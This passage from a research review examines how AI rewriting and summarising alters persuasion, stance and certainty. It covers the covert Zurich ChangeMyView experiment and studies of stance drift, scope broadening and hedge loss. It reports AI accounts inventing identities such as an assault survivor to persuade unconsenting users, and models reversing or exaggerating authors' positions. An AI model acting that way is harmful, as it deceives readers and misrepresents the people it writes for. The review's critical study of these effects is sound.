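The experiments also suggest that a rewrite limited to the author's claims will be less persuasive than one that adds information, because much of AI's persuasive advantage may come from supplying more information. The two goals in a request to "make this more persuasive without changing what it says" may therefore conflict, and the model has to prioritize one.

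### A hidden test on ChangeMyView

The participants in these experiments were paid. To test whether AI could also persuade people who were arguing by choice, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling its users. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's Reddit history. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed the comments.

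Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the model trained on winning comments 9%. Human comments received one just under 3% of the time.

The comparison with humans is the weaker part of the study, because posts were not randomly assigned to get a human or an AI reply. The AI posted the best of 16 attempts, on posts that the researchers had filtered, while the human figure covers anyone who replied directly to a post. The researchers also excluded posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and deletions were spread evenly across the conditions, the generic rate would be between 7% and 8%, which is still above the human rate but by much less. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* criticises the study for lacking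 controls for deleted posts, bots and trolls.

The comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is more reliable. Personalisation made no clear difference, as in the UK experiments. Imitating past winning comments worked less well than simply asking for a good reply, although the imitating model was a version of GPT-4o while the other conditions used several models. A rewriting tool built from the patterns in the previous section could likewise copy the surface features of winning comments and miss what made them win.

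Some of the AI's success may also have come from lies about who was speaking. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault and another that claimed to have been a surrogate mother. On the forum, sharing personal experience is associated with changing minds, so inventing it could help a model persuade people. A rewriting tool that did this would attribute experiences to the author that they never had.

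The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after data collection had ended. They complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated people who had not consented, broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, and switched to personalised arguments without a further ethical review. The researchers had also falsely told the models in the prompt that users had given informed consent. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are debating humans on the forum, which depends on that trust.

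The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had tested AI only on people who had asked for counterarguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The first point explains why they did not tell each user, but not why they did not ask the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. The university judged the risks minimal and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university's ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment, but the committee's decisions were not binding.

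The team then decided not to publish, so only a four-page summary with some figures is available. The summary is reasonable evidence that AI comments can earn deltas from unpaid users, but it only weakly supports the claim that they do so at "three to six times" the human rate. Without a full paper, readers can't tell how often the winning replies relied on an invented identity, which matters most for rewriting.

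### Moral reframing

People were changing an argument's premises to suit the audience long before language models could. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* defines moral reframing as arguing for one's own political position by appealing to the other side's moral values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did much of the early research, argued that advocates usually appeal to their own side's values and would persuade more opponents by appealing to the opponents' values. For example, a supporter of same-sex marriage who normally talks about equal rights might instead tell conservatives that gay couples are loyal citizens who want to take on the duties of family life.

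The evidence that moral reframing works is mixed. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, report that it helped candidates who favour redistribution. But according to *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, Voit and colleagues (2026) failed to replicate an earlier result on the environment in two preregistered studies. Appeals based on conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. The technique may still work for a skilled human who knows the audience, but these results give little reason to make it a default for AI.

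A survey that measured only the author's stance would find no drift in a reframed argument, such as the case against a new road rewritten around its cost to taxpayers, because only the reason has changed. But the new reason can affect which other policies readers support. Suppose someone supports wind farms because they cut carbon emissions, and a rewrite defends them because they make the country less dependent on foreign fuel. A reader who accepts the second argument has just as good a reason to support drilling for gas at home, which the author may oppose. By the test used so far, the reframed version is a different argument for the same conclusion.

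Most people have several reasons for what they believe, and reframing an argument around the one the listener cares about is ordinary courtesy if the author holds that reason. When they don't, a conditional can help: "If you want the country to import less fuel, wind farms would help." This commits the author to a factual claim about wind farms and fuel imports, but not to caring about imports. The author can then argue honestly from someone else's values, as long as the rewrite keeps the "if".

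### Doubts about effects in ordinary life

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they have agreed to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) built the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it into their estimates of what political persuasion costs. According to Simon, once they had included the cost of reaching people, they put AI persuasion at between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is cheaper by these estimates, but the saving is smaller than one might expect given that it writes arguments for almost nothing.

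The researchers who ran the experiments share some of these doubts. The conversations in the 2026 attitude experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. The effects also faded, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

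These are good reasons not to expect single conversations with chatbots to greatly change public opinion, but they apply less well to rewriting. A rewritten letter doesn't have to compete for attention as a chatbot does, because it reaches whoever would have read the original, such as the council, the newspaper's subscribers or the author's followers. But it is a single short text, which the experiments found less persuasive than a conversation, and none of them measured whether a text's effect lasts.

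Much of the possible harm from rewriting does not depend on whether the result persuades anyone. If a tool adds a false statistic to a resident's letter to the council, the resident has signed a false claim even if the council isn't persuaded.

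## Tests of whether an author's position survives AI editing

Some researchers have given models human drafts to edit and checked whether the author's position changed. One team instead told a model which position to argue and tested whether a reader could identify it from the text. Three of the four studies below report that positions often change, while the fourth reports that content survives and only writing styles become more alike. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measured change.

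### Student essays on self-driving cars

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, of the kind a local newspaper might print. An expert commented on everything from word choice to reasoning in each draft, and the students then revised their essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, so they could compare the models' changes with the students' own. The study used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas.

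The main comparison used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar wording or meaning lie close together. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, found the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. Plotted along those directions, each essay became a point and each revision an arrow from the old version to the new one. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were mostly longer and pointed the same way, into an area of the plot where no student's essay lay.

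The map shows that the models changed very different essays in a similar way, but it does not show what the change was. In their general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. Turning 86 personal essays into formal prose could produce parallel arrows even if every student's conclusion stayed the same. Abdulhai and colleagues think the essays also moved towards supporting self-driving cars. They support this with a handful of examples, because they did not score the stance of the revised essays.

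The examples do show real changes. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When claude-haiku corrected the grammar, it changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps" from the second. This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the edited argument contradicts itself.

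Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars and granted that both sides had valid points, but supported the cars overall. A general revision by gpt-5-mini kept the student's position but removed most of the concession to the other side. It reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and called deployment "the responsible course".

The most practically important finding, that even "minimal" edits produced large shifts, is weaker than it sounds. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix was to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which is a request for a new essay of about the same length.

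The models seem to have taken it that way. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much each revision's word frequencies differed from the draft's, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by claude-haiku averaged 0.476, while each of the three models averaged at least 0.57 on "minimal" revisions when it had the expert's comments.

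The grammar instruction was a fairer test, but the models usually also received the expert's comments, which could include requests for new evidence or clearer claims. Adding the comments roughly tripled the average shift, from 0.012 to 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. Without the comments, and measured with a different embedding model, grammar edits by these two models moved the essays by 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for "minimal" rewrites. A plain request to fix the grammar therefore changed little on average. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use AI only for proofreading, but a misplaced "not" can reverse a claim and might hardly change the embedding.

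### The case that only style changes

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about content. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite texts from seven collections, including short stories, research abstracts, local news and speeches in the US Congress, with ordinary improvements such as better grammar, clarity or flow. Rewriting made the texts more alike, reducing the variance in a measure of vocabulary and sentence complexity by 21–50%. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the study found that styles converge "without changing the overall meaning".

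The evidence about meaning comes mainly from embeddings too. Sourati and colleagues compared each original with its rewrite by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. In this study, 87% of the scores were above 0.95.

Two teams used embeddings to argue opposite positions on whether meaning survives AI editing, but both sets of measurements can be right. A similarity score of 0.95 means that a text and its rewrite are close on a scale that covers all kinds of writing, and much of that closeness comes from sharing a topic. Abdulhai and colleagues' map contains only essays about self-driving cars. With the topic fixed, the remaining variation comes from style, argument and stance, so a modest change can move an essay outside the region where human-written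 essays fall.

Neither measure separates style from meaning. "Closing Mill Lane would reduce injuries" and "Closing Mill Lane would not reduce injuries" differ by one word, so an embedding may place them close together although they contradict each other. A score of 0.95 doesn't show that an edit preserved the author's position unless texts with opposite conclusions are known to score lower.

Sourati and colleagues also checked by hand whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Four of them rated 20 pairs of originals and rewrites from 1 (different) to 3 (very similar), and the average was 2.97. But all 20 originals were short stories from Reddit, which need not take a position, and the top rating allowed minor differences. Raters would probably treat a deleted "perhaps" as minor in a story, though the same deletion could remove the author's main reservation from a letter to a council.

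Another of the study's results suggests that rewriting changes more than style. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the party of 710 members of Congress from their original speeches. When run on rewritten versions, the classifiers more often mislabeled Republicans as Democrats. This doesn't necessarily mean that the speeches changed position, because the classifiers relied on whatever word patterns went with each party. But vocabulary and position are hard to separate in politics. For example, "death tax" and "estate tax" name the same tax, but listeners can infer a good deal about what a speaker wants done with it from which term the speaker uses.

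### Posts that change sides

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures position more directly. It starts with texts that earlier researchers had labelled as for or against something. Some are Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Others are single sentences from the web about eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Abortion appears in both sets, so there are 13 topics in all.

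The researchers asked nine models to either improve an existing post or turn a sentence into a post, and instructed them to keep the user's voice and meaning. For existing posts, the researchers varied the request, asking the models to improve the text, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times.

The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts in favour and did the same for those against. A new text's score depends on which average it is closer to. They combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On the human posts, the combined score was on the correct side 86.6% of the time, ranging from 81.6% for feminism to 92.0% for climate change.

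The bias is the rewrite's score minus the original's. For example, a sarcastic post in which a feminist guesses that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" scored 0.704. Llama 3.1 8B's version, which describes its author as "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, a bias of +0.261. The bias is then averaged over equal numbers of posts for and against. If a model strengthens everyone's view equally, the rises on one side cancel the falls on the other, so the average measures only directional bias.

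The model gemma-3-12b-it showed a statistically significant bias on all six Twitter topics. It made posts less favourable to atheism and more favourable to the other five topics, including both Clinton and Trump. The other models gave broadly similar results, although the bias was indistinguishable from zero for a few combinations of model and topic.

These averages exclude rewrites that switched to the opposing position, on the reasoning that few users would publish a post contradicting their own view. An appendix counts those rewrites separately. The table gives the percentages for gemma-3-12b-it and for gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

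| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving a post** | | | | |
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
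| **Drafting a post from a sentence** | | | | |
| Abortion | 2.2 | 43.5 | 2.2 | 18.6 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Minimum wage | 1.8 | 10.2 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Cloning | 2.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| School uniforms | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

Suppose 100 people write posts in favour of feminism, another 100 write posts against it, and all of them publish whatever the model returns. At these rates, gemma-3-12b-it would turn the even split into about 160 to 40, and gpt-5.6-luna into about 118 to 82. Real users would catch some of these reversals, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

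The published examples include some reversals that an author would easily notice. In one post, the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" became "#ProChoice". Another post, which mocked alarm about melting ice and called climate change a hoax, became a serious report of new research on thinning ice.

Other examples raise doubts about the scoring. In one, the author jokes about being asked repeatedly whether they will become a vicar. The original scored 0.231 and the rewrite 0.061, which counts as a move against atheism, though neither version addresses whether God exists. On this topic, the score seems partly to measure how religious a text sounds. If the classifiers similarly score warm, polished prose as more supportive of feminism, some of the 60.8% is an artefact of the scoring.

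Random scoring errors would not push 60.8% of posts one way and 0.4% the other, but a systematic error could. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked for this by adding a range of political viewpoints to the model's instructions. The bias moved as expected, and on abortion it weakened and then reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to changes in position. The researchers acknowledge that a further check by human readers would be useful, and it matters most for the counts of reversals.

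### From a stated position to an argument and back

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested whether a position survives when a model writes an argument for it and then reads the argument back. For each of 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", they told a model to argue for one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The argument could be at most 100 words and could not name the stance. The same model, with no memory of writing the argument, then read it and picked the stance it expressed. They repeated this 100 times per stance for each proposition, producing about 56,000 arguments per model.

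The results for a proposition form a five-by-five transition matrix. Each row is the stance the model was instructed to express, and each column is the stance it later identified in the argument. Each cell is the probability that an argument written for the row's stance was identified as expressing the column's stance. The cells in the following invented example are counts out of 100 arguments.

| Told to express | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
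|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 80 | **15** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 10 | **70** | 20 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 | **15** | 85 |
| Disagree strongly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **100** |

Perfect preservation would put 100 in every cell on the diagonal. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal probabilities:

SPR = (1.00 + 0.15 + 0.70 + 0.15 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.60

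The remaining 0.40 is drift of three kinds. Polarisation, in which a moderate stance becomes the extreme one on the same side, accounts for (80 + 85)/500 = 0.33. Neutral arguments that the model read as taking a side account for 30/500 = 0.06, and flips to the opposite side for 5/500 = 0.01.

The invented numbers resemble GPT-5.4's real averages, which were 0.593 for preservation, 0.328 for polarisation and 0.018 for flipping. With the default prompts, preservation rates across the nine models ranged from 0.438 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.686 for GPT-4.1. Random guessing would score 0.2.

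GPT-5.4 preserves the author's exact position at a rate of 0.593, and most of its failures are shifts between "agree" and "agree strongly", or between "disagree" and "disagree strongly". If the test is only whether an argument stays for, against or neutral, polarisation and its opposite (0.002 for GPT-5.4) no longer count as failures. GPT-5.4 then scores about 0.92, GPT-4.1 about 0.95 and GPT-3.5-turbo about 0.68.

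The stricter measure is still right for some purposes, because a resident who only mildly favours closing a lane has reason to object if the council reads the letter as a demand. But the five labels don't mark where "agree" ends and "agree strongly" begins. The instructions also stop the writer from saying outright that the agreement is only moderate, which would be the most obvious signal.

Some of the polarisation may also come from the reading step. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about a single proposition, on abandoning AI, and found drift in both writing and reading. A majority of these readers judged the arguments written to "disagree" to be moderate, while GPT-5.4 consistently labelled them "disagree strongly". Individual readers matched the majority label only 74% of the time, so a perfect score may be impossible.

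The larger limitation here is that the test did not use anyone's draft. The model received only a label for a position and made up the reasons. This is closer to telling a chatbot "I'm mildly in favour of a higher fuel tax, write something for me" than to asking it to polish a finished letter. A draft gives a model many more clues to how strongly its author feels. It also contains particular reasons and qualifiers that a model can lose, and this test would not detect that loss.

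### Attempts to reduce the drift

Liu and colleagues tried several simple remedies on GPT-4o-mini, whose default preservation rate was 0.570. They shuffled the order of the answer options, gave the model worked examples, had it choose a stance in words before choosing a letter, and asked it to check its work. None raised the rate above 0.59.

The last remedy, which Liu and colleagues call reflection, worked better on GPT-5.4. After drafting an argument, the model had to compare it with the assigned stance and revise it if they did not match. At the reading step, it had to check its chosen label against the argument in the same way. This raised the preservation rate from 0.593 to 0.613. Telling the model to check as an impartial third party raised the rate to 0.637, and adding medium reasoning effort raised it to 0.775. Liu and colleagues did not test medium effort without the reflection prompt,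 so the prompt may have contributed little to the last increase.

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 got better at expressing and recognising mild opinions, but not at keeping neutral arguments neutral. Polarisation fell from 0.328 to 0.119, and the success rate for "agree" rose from 0.147 to 0.722, but the success rate for neutral arguments fell from 0.703 to 0.607. The improvement was almost entirely in strength of feeling, as the coarser score for whether an argument stayed for, against or neutral fell slightly, from about 0.92 to 0.91.

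### Which way positions move

The shifts differ between studies in direction as well as size. In Liu and colleagues' test, moderate views became more extreme on both sides. GPT-5.4 made 78% of the "agree" arguments and 86% of the "disagree" arguments more extreme, and it almost never made a committed argument neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that arguments moved towards one side, whichever side the author started on. Abdulhai and colleagues' examples also favour one side, but in their separate 100-person writing study, people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays.

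Differences between the tasks may account for much of this. Liu and colleagues told the model which side to argue, and a model given that instruction and only a hundred words tends to write a one-sided case. In the writing study, people could leave the answer to the model, which may then have set out both sides. A request to make a post more engaging doesn't call for a new position, but it encourages a change of tone, which can also change the position. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models the same topics under all three kinds of request.

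The direction in which a tool shifts authors' positions matters for public debate. Polarisation that affects both sides equally leaves the average opinion about where it was, but makes people seem further apart than they are. Someone reading rewritten letters about a fuel tax might conclude that hardly anyone is undecided about it. Directional bias instead makes one side look larger or more confident than it is. A tool could have both effects, and a single faithfulness score would not distinguish between them.

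### Why models might shift a position

Models' stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in their editing bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether a model's own opinions affect its edits by asking models to complete a statement of belief about each topic and comparing the answers with the biases in their editing. The correlation was .41 (r² ≈ 0.17). Atheism is the clearest exception, because the models spoke of it favourably but edited posts against it, so a developer who tested only what a model says about atheism would have predicted the wrong bias.

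Politeness may explain the atheism result better. Several of the published posts in favour of atheism mock Christianity, and a model asked for a more polished version tends to remove the mockery. One post says Jesus "wasn't real", but in its rewrite his story "continues to inspire". Removing ridicule would also help both Clinton and Trump, which a preference for either party would not easily explain. Tweets opposing feminism in the mid-2010s were presumably often rude too.

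Politeness can't explain all the reversals, though. The sentences about gun control and the death penalty came from the wider web and were arguments rather than jibes, but gpt-5.6-luna still reversed 20.8% of the sentences against gun control and only 0.6% of those in favour. It also reversed 11.2% of the sentences supporting the death penalty and 1.6% of those opposing it. On these topics, a political leaning in the model is the more natural explanation. Comparing equally polite arguments from both sides would help to separate the two causes.

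Both Sourati and colleagues and Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers train models. Learning to predict text favours common phrasings. Post-training uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this rewards text most people find convincing rather than text that matches what a particular author meant. They compare the result to clickbait. As support, they note that the models' revisions used both more emotional and more analytical language. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it. A test would compare the same model's edits before and after post-training.

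Some reversals look more like mistakes than preferences. Liu and colleagues inspected the generated arguments and noticed that models sometimes mishandled negation, that flips were common when a proposition contained a word such as "ban", and that cautious support could be mistaken for opposition. The student essay in which "perks" and "cons" changed places fits this pattern, since the sentence's meaning depends on a "not". With the third-party check alone, GPT-5.4 flipped 25% of "agree" arguments, but adding medium reasoning effort reduced this to 1%. This also suggests mistakes, since a settled preference for the other side would probably not disappear when the model reasoned more.

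These causes call for different remedies. More reasoning may help a model catch a lost "not". It is less likely to help when a model has been asked to sound engaging and drops the author's sarcasm to do so, because the edit appears to satisfy the instruction.

### How old and how small the tested models are

None of the four studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Sourati and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024. Abdulhai and colleagues chose small, cheap models from three leading companies. Eight of Tsirtsis and colleagues' nine models have openly available weights, and several are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Liu and colleagues ran their tests between January and March 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the newest model.

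Their results don't show that newer or larger models are reliably better at preserving an author's position. The proprietary gpt-5.6-luna reversed the stance of far fewer posts against feminism than gemma-3-12b-it did, but it reversed 20.8% of the sentences against gun control, compared with 15.4% for the larger gemma-3-27b-it. Llama 3.1 reversed 52% of posts against feminism with 8 billion parameters and 42% with 70 billion, while Qwen3 reversed 30% with 8 billion and 36% with 32 billion. With default prompts, GPT-5.4 preserved stances less well than the older GPT-4.1.

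## Tests of what simplifying and strengthening add or remove

A rewrite can leave an author on the same side of a question and still change the argument by dropping the limits on a claim or adding premises the author never gave. Most of the evidence on dropped limits comes from science and medicine, where authors choose qualifiers carefully and losing one can affect how a patient is treated. None of it involves political argument, but the same changes could occur in a letter or leaflet.

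### Bounded results that become general

Researchers have studied summarising more than any other kind of simplifying. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and abstracts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. The first turns a finding about a specified group into a generic, an unquantified claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second replaces the past tense, which reports what happened in one sample, with the present. The third turns a description into a recommendation.

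One of their examples comes from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control in youths" with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety that the original conclusion did not make. If the drug stopped working after a year, the trial's conclusion would still be true, but a doctor who had read only the summary would have expected the drug to keep working.

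All three changes appear in the invented leaflet on AI risk in the first section: "some models" became "models", "have ignored" became "ignore", and leaning towards a pause became saying "we need" one.

The table shows the percentage of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained at least one broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% did.

| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
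|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model here except Claude. Across the study, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request may backfire, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. A simpler explanation is that the instruction doesn't mention scope, and a broad claim such as "dulaglutide is effective" can still count as accurate.

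Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, though ChatGPT-4.5, at 41%, did better than ChatGPT-4o. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude's share also rose, from 19% for Claude 2 to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rates depend heavily on grammar. Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by type for the four older models, and in every condition, the number of summaries that gained a broad conclusion exactly equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This is probably because generics and recommendations are normally in the present tense, so changing the tense is enough to count. The measure therefore counts the dulaglutide summary the same as one that changes "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats among coffee drinkers to "does not significantly increase" them.

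Journals also have their own conventions. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, but 88 of the 100 from general science journals did, so models had little room to broaden the general science ones further. Grawitch's *AI Overgeneralizes Science* raises the related objection that the study treats any broadening of an abstract's wording as an error, even though an abstract is one of the most compressed and stylistically constrained parts of a paper.

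### Certainty that rises in the rewrite

A rewrite can remove the "may" from a claim without changing the claim's scope. Kaliutau cites a 2026 paper by Nnamdi and colleagues, *Epistemic erosion*, as showing that model summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text. Three other studies from 2026 measured this shift.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They then used an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human rater, to assess which version of each sentence sounded more certain. The judge wasn't told which version was the original, and it assessed each pair twice, with the order reversed. When models only paraphrased the scientific findings, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. The next table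 gives the percentages when models rewrote the findings as if for the *New York Times*.

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 |

Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards inflating certainty. That fits the Claude and Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 made findings less certain about twice as often as it made them more certain. Claude did well on scope in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but not on certainty in this one.

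The individual verdicts are uncertain, because the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs agreed with one another only weakly, although the LLM judge matched their average opinion better than a typical person did. Random errors should fall about equally in both directions, so the imbalance between the columns is better evidence than the totals, unless the judge wrongly rates smooth prose as confident.

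Repeated rewriting can add certainty more often than a single rewrite. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences expressed more certainty than the originals, and after five paraphrases, 40% did. Most changes to the scientific findings occurred in the first round. Certainty could build up in the same way in a letter that passes through a writing assistant, an email summary and a council's own summariser.

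*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) examined 1,200 clinical documents that three models either summarised for clinicians or rewrote for patients. When a condition such as pneumonia still appeared in the new text, the models kept the original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned about two in five mentions into definite statements and added caution to about one in fifty. More than a third of the phrases tested were flat denials such as "no" or "without", so these figures cover more than hedges.

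Failure to recognise uncertainty explains only part of this. When Du and colleagues asked gemini-2.5-flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time, but it kept the right level in fewer than half of its ordinary rewrites.

A model can also drop hedges while lengthening a text, so shortening isn't the whole explanation either. Ansari (2026), in *The Slop Paradox*, had the same model rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways. Summaries averaged about two-thirds of the original length and lost 44% of the hedges. Standardised reports grew to 4.6 times the original length and still lost 32%, while teaching examples grew to 3.7 times and lost 26%. Only 94 of the original reports contained hedges, and the count relied on a fixed list of phrases, so it would miss any hedge the model reworded into a phrase not on the list.

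Models may also rate broad claims as more believable than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than both laypeople and experts did. But Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's belief in a finding and how it changed that finding's certainty. Genre conventions are another possible explanation, since a model asked for journalism may write as confidently as journalists often do.

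Instructions that name the problem work better than a general request for accuracy. Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, which raised preservation of uncertainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, though never above 63%. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty, which together cut changes in the news task from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. That balance would help a public debate, where opposite errors partly cancel out, more than it would help an author whose own "probably" was removed.

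Advice about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is less settled. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a setting that preserves a claim's scope may still change its certainty.

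### Whether human intermediaries do better

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. People exaggerate research too, but the experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were "nearly five times" as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, that ratio would imply about 68% of the AI summaries, or a little over twice as many.

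Journalists are a less demanding comparison than specialists writing for specialists. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on news sentences that journalists had written about the same scientific findings. Certainty differed from the original in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This comparison is rough because the journalists had not been set the same task.

In the 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues, news stories overstated causal claims far more often when the press release had done so. This suggests that how often human writers overstate claims also depends on the material they are given. If journalists largely repeat claims as strongly as they receive them, an AI tool in the press office could do more damage than one in the newsroom.

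On this evidence, the tested models were worse than careful experts at keeping a claim's scope, and probably worse than science journalists at keeping its certainty. Even if the error rates were equal, wide use of a model would matter because the same tendencies would affect every user's text, whereas journalists' tendencies vary.

### Improved arguments

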